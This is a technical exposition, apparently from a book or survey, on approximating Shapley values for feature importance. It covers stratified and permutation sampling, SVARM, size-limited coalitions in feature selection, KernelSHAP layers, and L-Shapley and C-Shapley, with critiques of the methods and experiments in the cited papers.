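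Choosing the orders more carefully can also reduce computation. When orders are drawn independently, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes kernel herding, which picks each new order to fill gaps left by the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, this can make the error inversely proportional to the number of orders. The computation needed to choose the orders grows with the square of their number, but this matters little if every order involves training models.

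### Stratifying by coalition size

A feature often adds a lot to a small coalition and little to a large one. Permutation sampling leaves it to chance how often the feature arrives early or late, and that adds noise. Stratified sampling fixes the number of draws for each size. Let $\phi_{i,\ell}$ be the average gain of feature $i$ over all coalitions of $\ell$ other features, and $\sigma_{i,\ell}^2$ the variance of the gain within that size. The Shapley value is the plain average of the $\phi_{i,\ell}$ over the $n$ sizes, and the variance of a single gain in a random order splits into two parts:

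$$\sigma_i^2=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\ell}\sigma_{i,\ell}^2}_{\text{within sizes}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\ell}(\phi_{i,\ell}-\phi_i)^2}_{\text{between sizes}}.$$

Drawing equally many coalitions of each size removes the variance between sizes from the error. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) uses this split to prove that, for the same number of gains, stratified sampling with a suitable allocation never has higher variance than permutation sampling. In the four-feature example, A's average gain is 10 when it joins the empty coalition, and 7.3, 4.7 and 2 when it joins coalitions of one, two and three features. Of the total variance of 16, 8.9 is between sizes and 7.1 is within them.

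However, each gain drawn separately requires two coalition values, one with the feature and one without it, whereas permutation sampling gets $n$ gains from $n$ values. For the same number of coalition values, the stratified method therefore gets half as many gains per feature. With equal draws per size, it is more accurate only if the variance between sizes is larger than the variance within them, which is only just true for A.

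The best allocation samples each coalition size in proportion to the standard deviation of the marginal contributions at that size. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues estimate the spread from a first round of draws and report average gains of around 30%. In *Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions*, Kolpaczki (2025) points out that their formula mistakenly uses variances instead of standard deviations, so a corrected version might do somewhat better.

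### One coalition value for every feature

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoid the double cost by never computing a marginal contribution. Their method is called Stratified SVARM, short for Shapley Value Approximation without Requesting Marginals. It rests on the identity

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1}\left(\phi_{i,\ell}^{+}-\phi_{i,\ell}^{-}\right),$$

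where $\phi_{i,\ell}^{+}$ is the average value of all coalitions made up of $i$ and $\ell$ others, and $\phi_{i,\ell}^{-}$ is the average value of all coalitions of $\ell$ others without $i$. Any coalition contributes to one of these averages for each feature. If the draw is {A, C}, with value 10, it updates the "with" averages of A and C and the "without" averages of B and D. The algorithm works as follows:

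1. Compute the value of every coalition of size 1, $n-1$ and $n$. This takes $2n+1$ evaluations and settles several of the averages exactly.
2. Draw enough further coalitions to give every remaining average at least one value.
3. Draw a size between 2 and $n-2$, then a random coalition of that size, and update one average for each feature.
4. When the budget runs out, combine the averages with the formula above.

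For twenty features, the first two steps require 155 coalition evaluations, about as many as permutation sampling needs for eight orders. The estimates are unbiased. If the spread of coalition values stays bounded as features are added, the variance for $n$ features after $T$ evaluations is of order $\log n/(T-n\log n)$, compared with $n/T$ for permutation sampling.

SVARM's error depends on how much values vary among coalitions of the same size, while the error of permutation sampling depends on how much the gains vary. In a game without interactions, permutation sampling gives all the Shapley values exactly from a single order. SVARM would still have noise, because coalitions of the same size differ in value when their features have unequal worth. Its advantage in performance games therefore needs to be tested.

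Kolpaczki, Haselbeck and Hüllermeier (2024) ran that test in *How Much Can Stratification Improve the Approximation of Shapley Values?*, which Kolpaczki's thesis reprints. They used four datasets with 12 to 20 features, covering census incomes, bank marketing, bike rentals and German credit records. For every coalition, they trained a random forest of 20 trees on 70% of the rows and measured its accuracy on the rest, or its R² for the bike rentals. They computed the exact Shapley values, then ran each sampler 50 times and tracked its mean squared error as the number of evaluations grew.

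Stratified SVARM beat the methods that sample marginal contributions on all four tables. On one table, stratifying marginal contributions did worse than plain permutation sampling even with the ideal allocation, as one would expect if the contributions there vary mostly within coalition sizes. An adaptive version of SVARM divides half of its remaining budget evenly across sizes, then concentrates on those with the most spread. It lowered the final mean squared error by a further 28% and 33% on two of the tables, or 15% and 18% in root mean squared error.

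This is good evidence for tables of this size, where exact values are still within reach. For larger games the evidence comes from artificial ones with known answers, such as dividing the cost of a runway among 100 aircraft. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues found Stratified SVARM significantly better than permutation sampling there too. A very small budget reverses the ranking. Kolpaczki (2024), in *Comparing Shapley Value Approximation Methods for Unsupervised Feature Importance*, scored features of three unlabelled tables by how much information they share. SVARM was clearly the most accurate after its initial steps, but permutation sampling had the lowest error before that. With twelve features those steps take 77 evaluations, which may be all that someone with a slow model can afford. (How both compare with regression-based methods such as KernelSHAP is a matter for a later section.)

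### Features with close scores

Someone who wants to keep the ten best features cares about the order of the scores more than their exact values. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, work out what the order depends on. If $\phi_i>\phi_j$, the chance that $m$ rounds of sampling put the two features in the wrong order is approximately

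$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt m\,\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their gains. Take two features with scores of 0.020 and 0.018, and uncorrelated gains with a standard deviation of 0.03 each. After 100 orders the weaker feature still comes out ahead 32% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 1,200 orders, or 23,000 trained models for a table of twenty features. Halving the gap between the scores would quadruple both numbers.

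Redundant features are harder still, because whichever comes first in an order gets most of the credit. The gains of A and B always sum to 12, so when one is high the other is low. The variance of their difference is therefore 64, twice what independent draws would give. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier propose drawing one coalition per round and measuring every feature's gain against it, which requires $n+1$ values. The gains of A and B are then equal in two thirds of the rounds, and the variance of their difference falls to 21. In their experiments, the method that estimated the scores most accurately overall was not always the best at finding the top few features.

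*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) shows that the top five features in a census income table can change from one sampling run to the next. It offers tests for whether an observed ranking is correct, and samplers designed to return the same top set in, say, 90% of repeated runs. This guarantee covers only sampling noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares this noise with the effect of retraining the model, using KernelSHAP on 435 pairs of features. Estimation noise made the order of 47 pairs unstable when the method filled in missing features from 50 background rows, and 18 pairs when it used 200. Across 20 separately trained neural networks, 380 pairs were unstable. More sampling would settle the order for any one of those networks, but another network could still rank the features differently.

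## What happens when coalitions are limited to a small size?

Adding features in random order means training models on large feature sets. With 2,000 features, the average coalition along a random order contains about 1,000. A common shortcut is to evaluate only coalitions of a few features. This estimates a different quantity from the Shapley value, so evaluating more small coalitions cannot remove all of the error.

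### The Contribution-Selection Algorithm

Cohen, Dror and Ruppin (2005), in *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, used the shortcut in their Contribution-Selection Algorithm, and published a journal version in 2007. The value of a coalition is the accuracy, on validation rows, of a classifier trained on its features. The forward version starts with no features selected and works in rounds:

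1. Draw many random sets of $d$ candidate features, and put each set in a random order.
2. Add the features of each set one at a time to those already selected. Train a classifier after each addition, and credit the new feature with the change in accuracy.
3. Average each feature's credits.
4. Select the features with the highest averages, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they exceed a threshold. Stop when no candidate does.

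The backward version starts with all the features and removes those with the lowest averages in each round, until every remaining feature has an average above the threshold. It draws its random sets from the remaining features and trains classifiers only on those sets.

Cohen and colleagues justify the limit $d$ by assuming that, in most realistic cases, significant interactions involve far fewer features than the dataset contains. At $d=1$, the forward version becomes greedy search, which repeatedly adds the single feature that helps most.

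Limiting coalition size makes each classifier much smaller, which matters a lot with 20,000 columns. Measuring each gain still takes about one classifier. The algorithm also still has to sample, because there are too many allowed coalitions to evaluate them all. For example, 278 features have about $10^{30}$ subsets of size 20.

### How well the algorithm selected features

Cohen and colleagues tested it on seven datasets: two collections of Reuters news stories, heart recordings (Arrhythmia), images on web pages that may be advertisements, another text collection (Dexter), and two cancer datasets (Arcene and I2000). The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last column has the best result among the other methods they tried, including using all the features.

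| Dataset | Features | $d$ | Test cases | Greedy, $d=1$ | Forward | Backward | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters1 | 1,579 | 20 | 145 | 92.4 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Reuters2 | 1,587 | 20 | 164 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 91.4 |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 20 | 140 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Internet Ads | 1,558 | 20 | 800 | none selected | 95.6 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Dexter | 20,000 | 12 | 300 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
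| Arcene | 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 58.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| I2000 | 2,000 | 3 | 22 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

Backward elimination had the best or joint best result on five of the seven datasets, but the test sets are small. It beat the next best method by three news stories on Reuters2, three images on Internet Ads, three patients on Arcene and six on Arrhythmia. Even the six-patient lead is less than one standard error if the two methods make independent errors. On I2000, where one patient changes the result by 4.5 points, it tied with a filter that ranks features by mutual information. The results show that the algorithm is competitive but are weak evidence that it is better.

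The results give some evidence that $d$ should be larger than 1. On four datasets, the forward version and the greedy search both added one feature per round, so they differed mainly in $d$. Raising $d$ from 1 to 20 led to six more correctly classified test cases on Reuters1, six more on Arrhythmia, and two fewer on Reuters2. On Internet Ads, the greedy search stopped without selecting anything because no single feature changed the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier, while the algorithm with $d=20$ selected eight features and reached 95.6% accuracy. The gaps on Dexter and Arcene are larger, but they may not be due to $d$ alone, because the forward version added 50 or 100 features at a time on these datasets and had an extra tuning step on Dexter.

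None of these experiments compares the limited scores with unlimited ones, so they cannot show how much the limit distorts the scores. The scores were also noisy. Cohen and colleagues wanted each feature to appear in more than five random sets per round, but their settings give an average of only 2.1 appearances for Dexter (3,500 sets of 12 features out of 20,000) and 3 for I2000. With so few appearances, many features must have been kept or dropped by chance.

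Their explanation for the success of backward elimination is that coincidences harm it less. With thousands of features and few rows, some useless features look good by chance. Forward selection may pick one of these instead of an informative feature, while backward elimination can keep both.

### The size-limited Shapley value

In a random order of $d$ features, feature $i$ is equally likely to be in any of the $d$ positions, and the features ahead of it are a random coalition of that size. The average in step 3 therefore estimates

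$$\phi_i^{(d)}=\frac1d\sum_{\ell=0}^{d-1}\phi_{i,\ell},$$

where $\phi_{i,\ell}$ is, as before, the average gain of $i$ over all coalitions of $\ell$ other features. This is the size-limited Shapley value. At $d=1$ it is the feature's value alone, and at $d=n$ it is the ordinary Shapley value. In the later rounds of the forward version, the same formula applies to the remaining candidates, with the selected features always present.

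Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021), in *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, use the same formula in a prediction game, where $v$ is a classifier's confidence for one input. They call it the depth-$k$ influence, with $k$ in place of $d$, and tested it on 243 datasets; the results are in the next section. They justify the limit by saying that larger coalitions affect the Shapley value less and take the most computation.

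Limiting coalitions to a small size reduces computation, but it ignores large coalitions that matter to the Shapley value. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) points out. With 20 features, sizes 10 to 19 therefore carry half of the total weight. Ferrettini and colleagues defend the Shapley weights by arguing that a feature which still changes the result within a large group must be very influential, but a small $k$ leaves out those cases.

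Marginal contributions often shrink as coalitions grow, because more of the other features overlap with the new one. Gains near zero still belong in the average, so leaving them out makes the feature look more valuable than it is.

An analyst can reduce computation without favouring small coalitions by using fewer coalitions of every size. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes such a method for weighted voting games. It uses one random coalition of each size from 1 to $n$.

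### False alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors sound many false alarms. In *A Feature Selection Method Based on Shapley Value to False Alarm Reduction*, Zaeri-Amirani, Afghah and Mousavi (2018) also used the size-limited value, to look for features that tell true alarms from false ones. They had recordings for 220 alarms, 50 of them true, and computed 20 summary statistics for each of 19 signals derived from heart activity, blood pressure and pulse, which gave 380 features. The value of a coalition was a weighted average of sensitivity (the share of true alarms that the classifier recognises) and specificity (the share of false alarms that it recognises). For each feature, they averaged the gains from adding it to 100 coalitions of each size below 20.

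Zaeri-Amirani and colleagues write that they limit the coalition size because there is no considerable correlation among features in large coalitions. This reason is wrong because the correlation between two features is a property of the data and does not depend on how many other features are in the coalition. Large coalitions are also the most certain to contain correlated features. The features are statistics of only 19 signals, so any coalition of 20 or more features must include two statistics of the same signal. The statistics used include both the variance and the standard deviation, which are interchangeable for a decision tree. Zaeri-Amirani and colleagues also acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that limiting the coalition size degrades performance.

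Their procedure has a second bias. A genetic algorithm chooses the 100 coalitions by searching for those in which the feature adds the most, so a plain average of the gains would be too high. To correct this, they treat the gains as the maxima of large samples and fit an extreme-value distribution with a location $u$ and a scale $\alpha$. They take $u$ as the mean of all the gains, but $u$ is the location of the maxima. For the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, for example, $u$ is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The scores therefore favour features that help a lot in a few coalitions over features that help a little in many.

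The 20 features with the highest scores gave a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.75. Selecting 20 features by mutual information, which looks at one feature at a time, gave the same sensitivity and specificity and a larger area under the ROC curve (0.84, compared with 0.81), which measures how well a classifier ranks true alarms above false ones. With 50 true alarms, detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by two percentage points, so the two selections are about equally good. The Shapley scores needed 760,000 marginal contributions for each setting of the weights, or about 1.5 million classifiers at two per contribution. That many classifiers would be enough for 4,000 random orders of all 380 features, although most of the classifiers would be larger and slower to train.

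In an earlier study of the same problem, *A Shapley Value Solution to Game Theoretic-based Feature Reduction*, Afghah, Razi and Najarian used a much lower limit. They repeatedly divided the features at random into groups of four and computed Shapley values within each group. They conjectured that the best group size for their data was between three and six and said their simulations confirmed this, but they reported results only for groups of four. They classified about 75% of alarms correctly using their 30 selected features, compared with 69% using the best of the other selection methods.

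### How much of an interaction remains

The random groups suggest a way to work out what the limit does in general. The size-limited value of feature $i$ is its average Shapley value in a smaller table, which contains $i$ and $d-1$ other features drawn at random. Suppose $i$ belongs to a set $T$ of $r$ features with dividend $m(T)$. The smaller table contains this interaction only if the draw includes the other $r-1$ members of $T$. The probability of that is

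$$\binom{n-r}{d-r}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{d-1}=\binom{d-1}{r-1}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{r-1}.$$

When all of $T$ is present, $i$ gets its usual share, $m(T)/r$. Adding up all the sets that contain $i$ gives

$$\phi_i^{(d)}=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\binom{d-1}{|T|-1}}{\binom{n-1}{|T|-1}}\cdot\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

The only difference from the ordinary Shapley value is the fraction of binomial coefficients. It is 1 for a single feature, so a feature's own effect counts in full. For a pair it is $(d-1)/(n-1)$, and for larger sets it is smaller still:

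| Dataset | Features | $d$ | Weight kept by a pair | Weight kept by a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 20 | 6.9% | 0.45% |
| Intensive-care alarms | 380 | 20 | 5.0% | 0.24% |
| Reuters1 | 1,579 | 20 | 1.2% | 0.014% |
| I2000 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.00005% |
| Dexter | 20,000 | 12 | 0.055% | 0.00003% |
| Arcene | 10,000 | 5 | 0.040% | 0.00001% |

The assumption that interactions involve only a few features is not enough to justify the limit. If only pairs of features interacted in Dexter, a limit of $d=12$ would still remove 99.9% of the weight of each pair's interaction, because two particular features out of 20,000 rarely appear in the same small set. To keep half of the weight, $d$ would have to be about half of $n$, the number of features. If no features interact, the limit is harmless, but then $d=1$ is enough.

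Interactions spread over many partners are preserved better. If $i$ has an average dividend of $\bar m$ with each of the other $n-1$ features, pairs contribute $(d-1)\bar m/2$ to its size-limited value, as if $i$ had $d-1$ typical partners. A feature that overlaps slightly with thousands of others therefore still loses some credit for the overlap, while a feature that needs one particular partner gets almost no credit for that interaction.

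In the four-feature example, A and B overlap, C and D are useful only together, and the scores change with $d$ as follows:

| $d$ | A and B, each | C and D, each | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 1 | 19.33 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 2 | 18.67 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

When $d$ is small, the redundant pair scores too high and the synergistic pair too low. The scores also no longer add up to 18, the performance with all four features. Rescaling them to add up to 18 would not fix the proportions. At $d=2$, A would get 8.07 and C would get 0.93.

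In some games, limiting coalition size can only lower the scores. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) ranks the columns of unlabelled tables by the information they share, and its bounded variant considers only subsets up to a chosen size. The number of subsets then grows as a power of the number of features instead of doubling with each one. The value of a coalition is its total correlation, which is the sum of the columns' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. A column that joins a coalition adds its mutual information with the columns already there. This gain cannot fall as the coalition grows, so the bounded variant leaves out the largest gains.

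### Does selection need accurate scores?

Feature selection needs only the order of the scores, so their sum does not matter. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that people often regard the efficiency axiom as redundant when only the ranking matters. It adds that some scores without efficiency, such as weighted Banzhaf values, often do better than Shapley values in practical tasks. The size-limited value also gives up efficiency but keeps symmetry, additivity and the null-player property.

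Limiting coalition size can also change the order of the features. In the example, A ranks above C at every $d$. If C and D together added 16 points instead of 6, their true Shapley values would be 8 each, more than A's 6. But C would still rank below A at $d=2$, with 2.67 against 8.67, and at $d=3$, with 5.33 against 7.33.

The Contribution-Selection Algorithm scores the remaining features again after each choice. In the original example, suppose that it selects one feature per round and has already chosen A. At $d=1$, B now scores 2, and C and D score zero. At $d=2$, B also scores 2, but C and D score 1.5 each, because only three candidates are left and C is now paired with D more often. Both versions choose B next. At $d=1$, C and D again score zero, so the search stops with 12 of the 18 points. At $d=2$, they now score 3 each, so the algorithm selects both, one after the other, and reaches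 all 18 points. Cohen and colleagues had this benefit in mind when they chose to base the stopping rule on contribution scores instead of stopping at the first round without a gain in accuracy.

Rescoring handles redundancy well even at $d=1$. Once A is selected, every coalition includes it, so B's score drops from 10 to 2. The forward version therefore needs $d>1$ only to capture interactions among features it has not yet selected.

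In backward elimination, the weight of an interaction rises as the pool of features shrinks. For Arrhythmia the algorithm removed up to 50 features per round, so the pool could shrink from 278 to 28 in five rounds. A pair would then keep 70% of its weight, up from 6.9%, and the last decisions would use values close to real Shapley values. But the algorithm removes the first 50 features while interactions still have little weight, and it never brings one back. On Dexter it stopped with 717 features, when a pair still kept only 1.5% of its weight. On Arcene it stopped with 7,200, and a pair never kept more than 0.06%. Backward elimination worked on Arcene, but probably not because it could find particular pairs of features that help each other.

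### Exact scores from the same small coalitions

At $d=2$, the method evaluates the empty coalition, four single features and six pairs, and these 11 values already contain the information needed about C and D. They determine every dividend of order one or two, and splitting these equally as before gives 6, 6, 3 and 3, the exact Shapley values. This works because no set of more than two features interacts in this game. In any $k$-additive game, the values of all coalitions with at most $k$ features are enough to compute exact Shapley values. The assumption of low interaction order therefore justifies evaluating only small coalitions, but not averaging the gains over them.

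If only pairs interact, there is also a correction that needs no separate dividends. A pair keeps the fraction $(d-1)/(n-1)$ of its weight, so dividing by that fraction restores it:

$$\phi_i=\phi_i^{(1)}+\frac{n-1}{d-1}\left(\phi_i^{(d)}-\phi_i^{(1)}\right).$$

For A at $d=2$ this is 10 + 3 × (8.67 − 10) = 6. The correction also works when the analyst samples only some of the small coalitions, but it multiplies the sampling error in the bracket by $(n-1)/(d-1)$, which is about 15 for Arrhythmia and 1,800 for Dexter.

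Computing all the dividends has the same weakness. With 100 features, the formula for feature $i$ subtracts $v(\{i\})$ once for each of the 99 pairs that include it. If the measured coalition values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, each feature's score has a standard error of nearly 10 points. Accuracy on a test set of 1,000 rows typically has a standard error of around one point, although errors measured on the same rows partly cancel. For retrained models, the method therefore seems practical only with few features or very large test sets.

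Limiting coalitions to a small size can also fail when there is no noise. When we kept only singles and pairs, five exact copies of a feature worth 10 points on its own each got a score of −10. How often real tables come close to that case is covered in a later section. Training one extra model on all the features helps detect such failures. Its performance is $v(N)$, and the scores must add up to $v(N)$ if no set of more than two features interacts. A large gap between the two therefore means that larger sets interact.

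### Keeping the largest coalitions as well

Another way to restrict coalitions is to keep the smallest and largest and skip those in between. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, tried this with KernelSHAP, which estimates the Shapley values of a prediction by fitting a weighted linear regression to coalition values. They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with exactly one feature present or absent, layer 2 those with exactly two present or absent, and so on. With 15 features, the first three layers have 30, 210 and 910 coalitions.

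KernelSHAP normally evaluates some outer layers completely and uses the rest of its budget on random coalitions from all the remaining layers. Two runs on the same input can therefore give different features as the most important. Kelodjou and colleagues fill the layers in order, from the outside in, and draw random coalitions only from the first layer that the budget cannot fully cover. With a budget of 1,200 coalitions and 15 features, KernelSHAP draws 960 at random, and their version draws 50. If the budget ends at the edge of a layer, no coalitions are drawn at random, so every run gives the same answer. In their tests, the top four features were then the same in all 20 runs.

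An answer can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, so the more important question is how close it is to the Shapley values. Using only layer 1, which has $2n$ coalitions, they derive a closed formula. First take the average of a feature's gain when it is alone and its gain when it comes last:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\tfrac12\left[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\right].$$

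The next step adds the same constant to every feature's score so that the scores sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In the four-feature example, each Shapley value is halfway between these two gains, so the averages are already exact and the constant is zero. This calculation uses 10 coalition values, including those of the empty and full coalitions, while the size-limited value at $d=2$ needs 11 and gives 8.67 and 1.

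Dividends explain the difference. A feature's gain when alone includes none of its interaction dividends, and its gain when last includes all of them. The average of the two gives it half of each dividend, which is the correct share when the interaction is between two features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove more generally that KernelSHAP is exact for games without interactions above order two if it evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement and has enough distinct coalitions to solve the regression. Layer 1 consists of such pairs. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why this pairing helps in general by showing that it is equivalent to fitting a model with pairwise interactions.

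For larger sets of features, a weight of one half is too large. If we add an independent feature worth 4 points to the five copies of a 10-point feature, each copy has a true Shapley value of 2, but its average is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The independent feature's average is 4, so the copies wrongly rank above it. The six averages add up to 29, but $v(N)$ is 14, so the method subtracts 2.5 from each, leaving 2.5 for each copy and 1.5 for the independent feature. A useless column in the same table would get a negative score, because the correction applies to every feature, even one that didn't contribute to the excess. Kelodjou and colleagues prove that their scores satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency, but the null-player property does not hold.

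They compared the layer-1 scores with exact ones on five datasets, using three kinds of model for each. On the Boston housing data, the average Kendall's tau was at least 0.91 for all three models. The worst case was a random forest on credit card data, with a tau of 0.64, which means about 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. Their description of the ranks as almost the same overstates the agreement there. The sizes of the scores were also sometimes far off. For the same forest, the layer-1 scores explained only 2% of the variance of the exact ones, hardly better than giving all features an equal score, although this case used only ten inputs.

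These were all prediction games, where $v(N)$ and $v(N\setminus\{i\})$ are outputs of one trained model. In a feature-selection game, layer 1 requires training one model on each feature alone and another on all the others. Half of every score then comes from ablation, which measured mostly training noise on the MNIST pixels, so the scores would include half of that noise. For a table the size of Dexter, layer 1 would also require training 20,000 models on 19,999 features each.

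## Can known relations between features show which coalitions to skip?

Coalitions limited in size usually leave out features related to the one being evaluated. An analyst who knows which features are related can choose coalitions that include them and skip the rest. In text and images, position provides this information, since nearby words or pixels are usually related. For an ordinary table, the analyst has to rely on expertise or infer the relations from the data.

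### Neighbours on a graph

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, place the features on a graph, which is a line for a sentence and a grid for an image. The neighbourhood $N_k(i)$ contains feature $i$ and every feature at most $k$ steps away. L-Shapley, where L stands for local, applies the ordinary Shapley formula to the neighbourhood alone:

$$\hat\phi_i^{k}=\frac{1}{|N_k(i)|}\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N_k(i)\\ i\in T}}\binom{|N_k(i)|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1}\left[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\right].$$

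The method explains single predictions, not performance over a dataset. The value $v(T)$ is an expected log probability. It measures how well the model, using only the features in $T$, predicts the output it gives with all the features.

L-Shapley keeps every dividend inside the neighbourhood in full and drops every dividend that reaches outside it. Its error is therefore

$$\phi_i-\hat\phi_i^{k}=\sum_{T\ni i,\;T\not\subseteq N_k(i)}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

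In the earlier four-feature example, A and B overlap, and C and D are useful only together. On the line A–B–C–D, L-Shapley with $k=1$ gives the exact scores of 6, 6, 3 and 3. On the line A–C–B–D, the members of each pair are two steps apart, so A and B get 10 each and C and D get 0.

On a line, each additional word adds $2^{2k}$ new coalitions, which is 4 at $k=1$ and 1,024 at $k=5$. Grids require more coalitions. A pixel and its four neighbours have 32, and the 13 pixels within two steps have 8,192.

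C-Shapley, where C stands for connected, also skips coalitions with gaps. To score "not" in "It is not heartwarming", it uses "not heartwarming" but not "It not heartwarming". If $\mathcal C_k(i)$ contains the connected subsets of the neighbourhood that include $i$, the score is

$$\tilde\phi_i^{k}=\sum_{U\in\mathcal C_k(i)}\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\left[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\right].$$

The weight is the probability that, when words are added in a random order, the unbroken run of words around $i$ is exactly $U$ once $i$ is added. This happens if the other members of $U$ are already there and the two words bordering $U$ are not. A word has only $(k+1)^2$ such runs within $k$ steps, or 36 at $k=5$.

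These weights are correct only for runs with a word on each side. A run that reaches the end of the sentence or of the neighbourhood should have a larger weight. Without that correction, the weights at $k=1$ add up to 8/15 in the middle of a text, so a word that adds 10 to every coalition would score 5.3. A single pixel on a grid has four neighbours, so its weight should be 1/5 instead of 1/3. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by fitting a weighted regression to the values of short runs or small image patches.

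### When neighbours are enough

The error bounds use a measure of dependence called absolute mutual information,

$$I_a(X;Z)=\mathbb E\left|\log\frac{p(X,Z)}{p(X)\,p(Z)}\right|,$$

which is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are independent. Let $S$ be a part of the neighbourhood that includes $i$, let $U$ be any subset of $S$ without $i$, and let $V$ be any set of features outside $S$. If all such sets satisfy

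$$I_a(X_i;X_V\mid X_U)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad I_a(X_i;X_V\mid X_U,Y)\le\varepsilon,$$

then the expected error of L-Shapley is at most $4\varepsilon$. C-Shapley also requires the same two inequalities for every connected set around $i$ and all features that do not touch it. Its bound is $6\varepsilon$, provided that the weights include the correction for the ends.

The proof compares a feature's gain with and without the distant features $V$ in the coalition. The difference between the two gains consists of two log ratios, one for each inequality, so its expected size is at most $2\varepsilon$. Averaging over coalitions does not increase this bound. The case where $S$ is smaller than the neighbourhood adds another $2\varepsilon$ to the bound, and dropping the disconnected coalitions adds $2\varepsilon$ more.

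Because $U$ can be empty, the conditions require a word to be almost independent of distant words even when the words between them are unknown. A text in which each word depends only on the previous one meets this requirement only if the dependence between words fades within a few words.

The inequality that includes the label $Y$ is harder still to satisfy. Suppose two distant words are independent, and each gives some evidence about whether a review is positive. If the review is known to be positive although one of the words is negative, the other word is more likely to be positive, so the two are no longer independent. With two classes, both conditions can hold exactly only if either the word itself or everything far from it carries no information about the class. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the evidence is all in one place. (L-Shapley can still be accurate elsewhere, for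 example when distant parts of the input simply add to the output.)

### Tests on text and images

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three text classifiers, using 1,000 test documents for each. They masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. Every method could use four model evaluations per word, which limited L-Shapley to the two adjacent words and C-Shapley to runs of up to four words.

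L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, classified by a recurrent network, C-Shapley did best by a large margin but L-Shapley did poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest this is likely because the network responds to longer phrases. C-Shapley also did best on two sets of images, where L-Shapley would have needed nearly 16,000 evaluations per image.

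The results are good evidence that methods using local coalitions find influential words and pixels with few model evaluations. They do not measure how close the scores are to exact Shapley values, which are infeasible to compute for inputs of this length.

### Groups found from the data

Columns of a table have no natural neighbours, but an analyst can look for groups in the data. *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure*, a 2018 paper on brain networks, does this by detecting communities in a network of connected brain regions and computing Shapley values within each community. Ferrettini and colleagues compared several ways to form groups in ordinary tables:

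- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds weighted sums of features that capture most of the variation. Features with nearly the largest weight in the same sum form a group.
- The variance inflation factor (VIF) of a feature is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ measures how well a linear regression predicts it from the other features. If removing one feature makes another's factor fall sharply, the two go into the same group.
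- Spearman grouping puts each feature with those that have the highest rank correlation with it.
- Reverse VIF and reverse Spearman do the opposite and group weakly related features.

A feature's score is its Shapley value within its group. If it belongs to several groups, its score is an average weighted by the factorial of each group's size, so a group of five counts 20 times as much as a group of three. If the groups do not overlap and have at most $c$ features each, scoring $n$ features takes about $2^c n/c$ coalitions. The method fails when interacting features end up in different groups.

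Ferrettini and colleagues ran the test on 243 datasets with at most nine features, so that they could compute exact scores for comparison. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a support vector machine, and retrained both for every coalition.

The depth-$k$ scores, which limit coalitions to $k$ features, became more accurate as $k$ grew. Scoring each feature alone was the least accurate method, especially in tables with more features. For random forests, TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, had an error between those of depth 4 and depth 5. Part of that error must come from the definition of the game, because TreeSHAP does not retrain the model.

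Among the grouping methods, reverse VIF was the most accurate in most settings. Ferrettini and colleagues suggest that weakly correlated features better represent the diversity of possible explanations. But reverse VIF also formed the largest groups and was the slowest of the methods they kept for closer comparison, so its accuracy may instead come from evaluating more coalitions.

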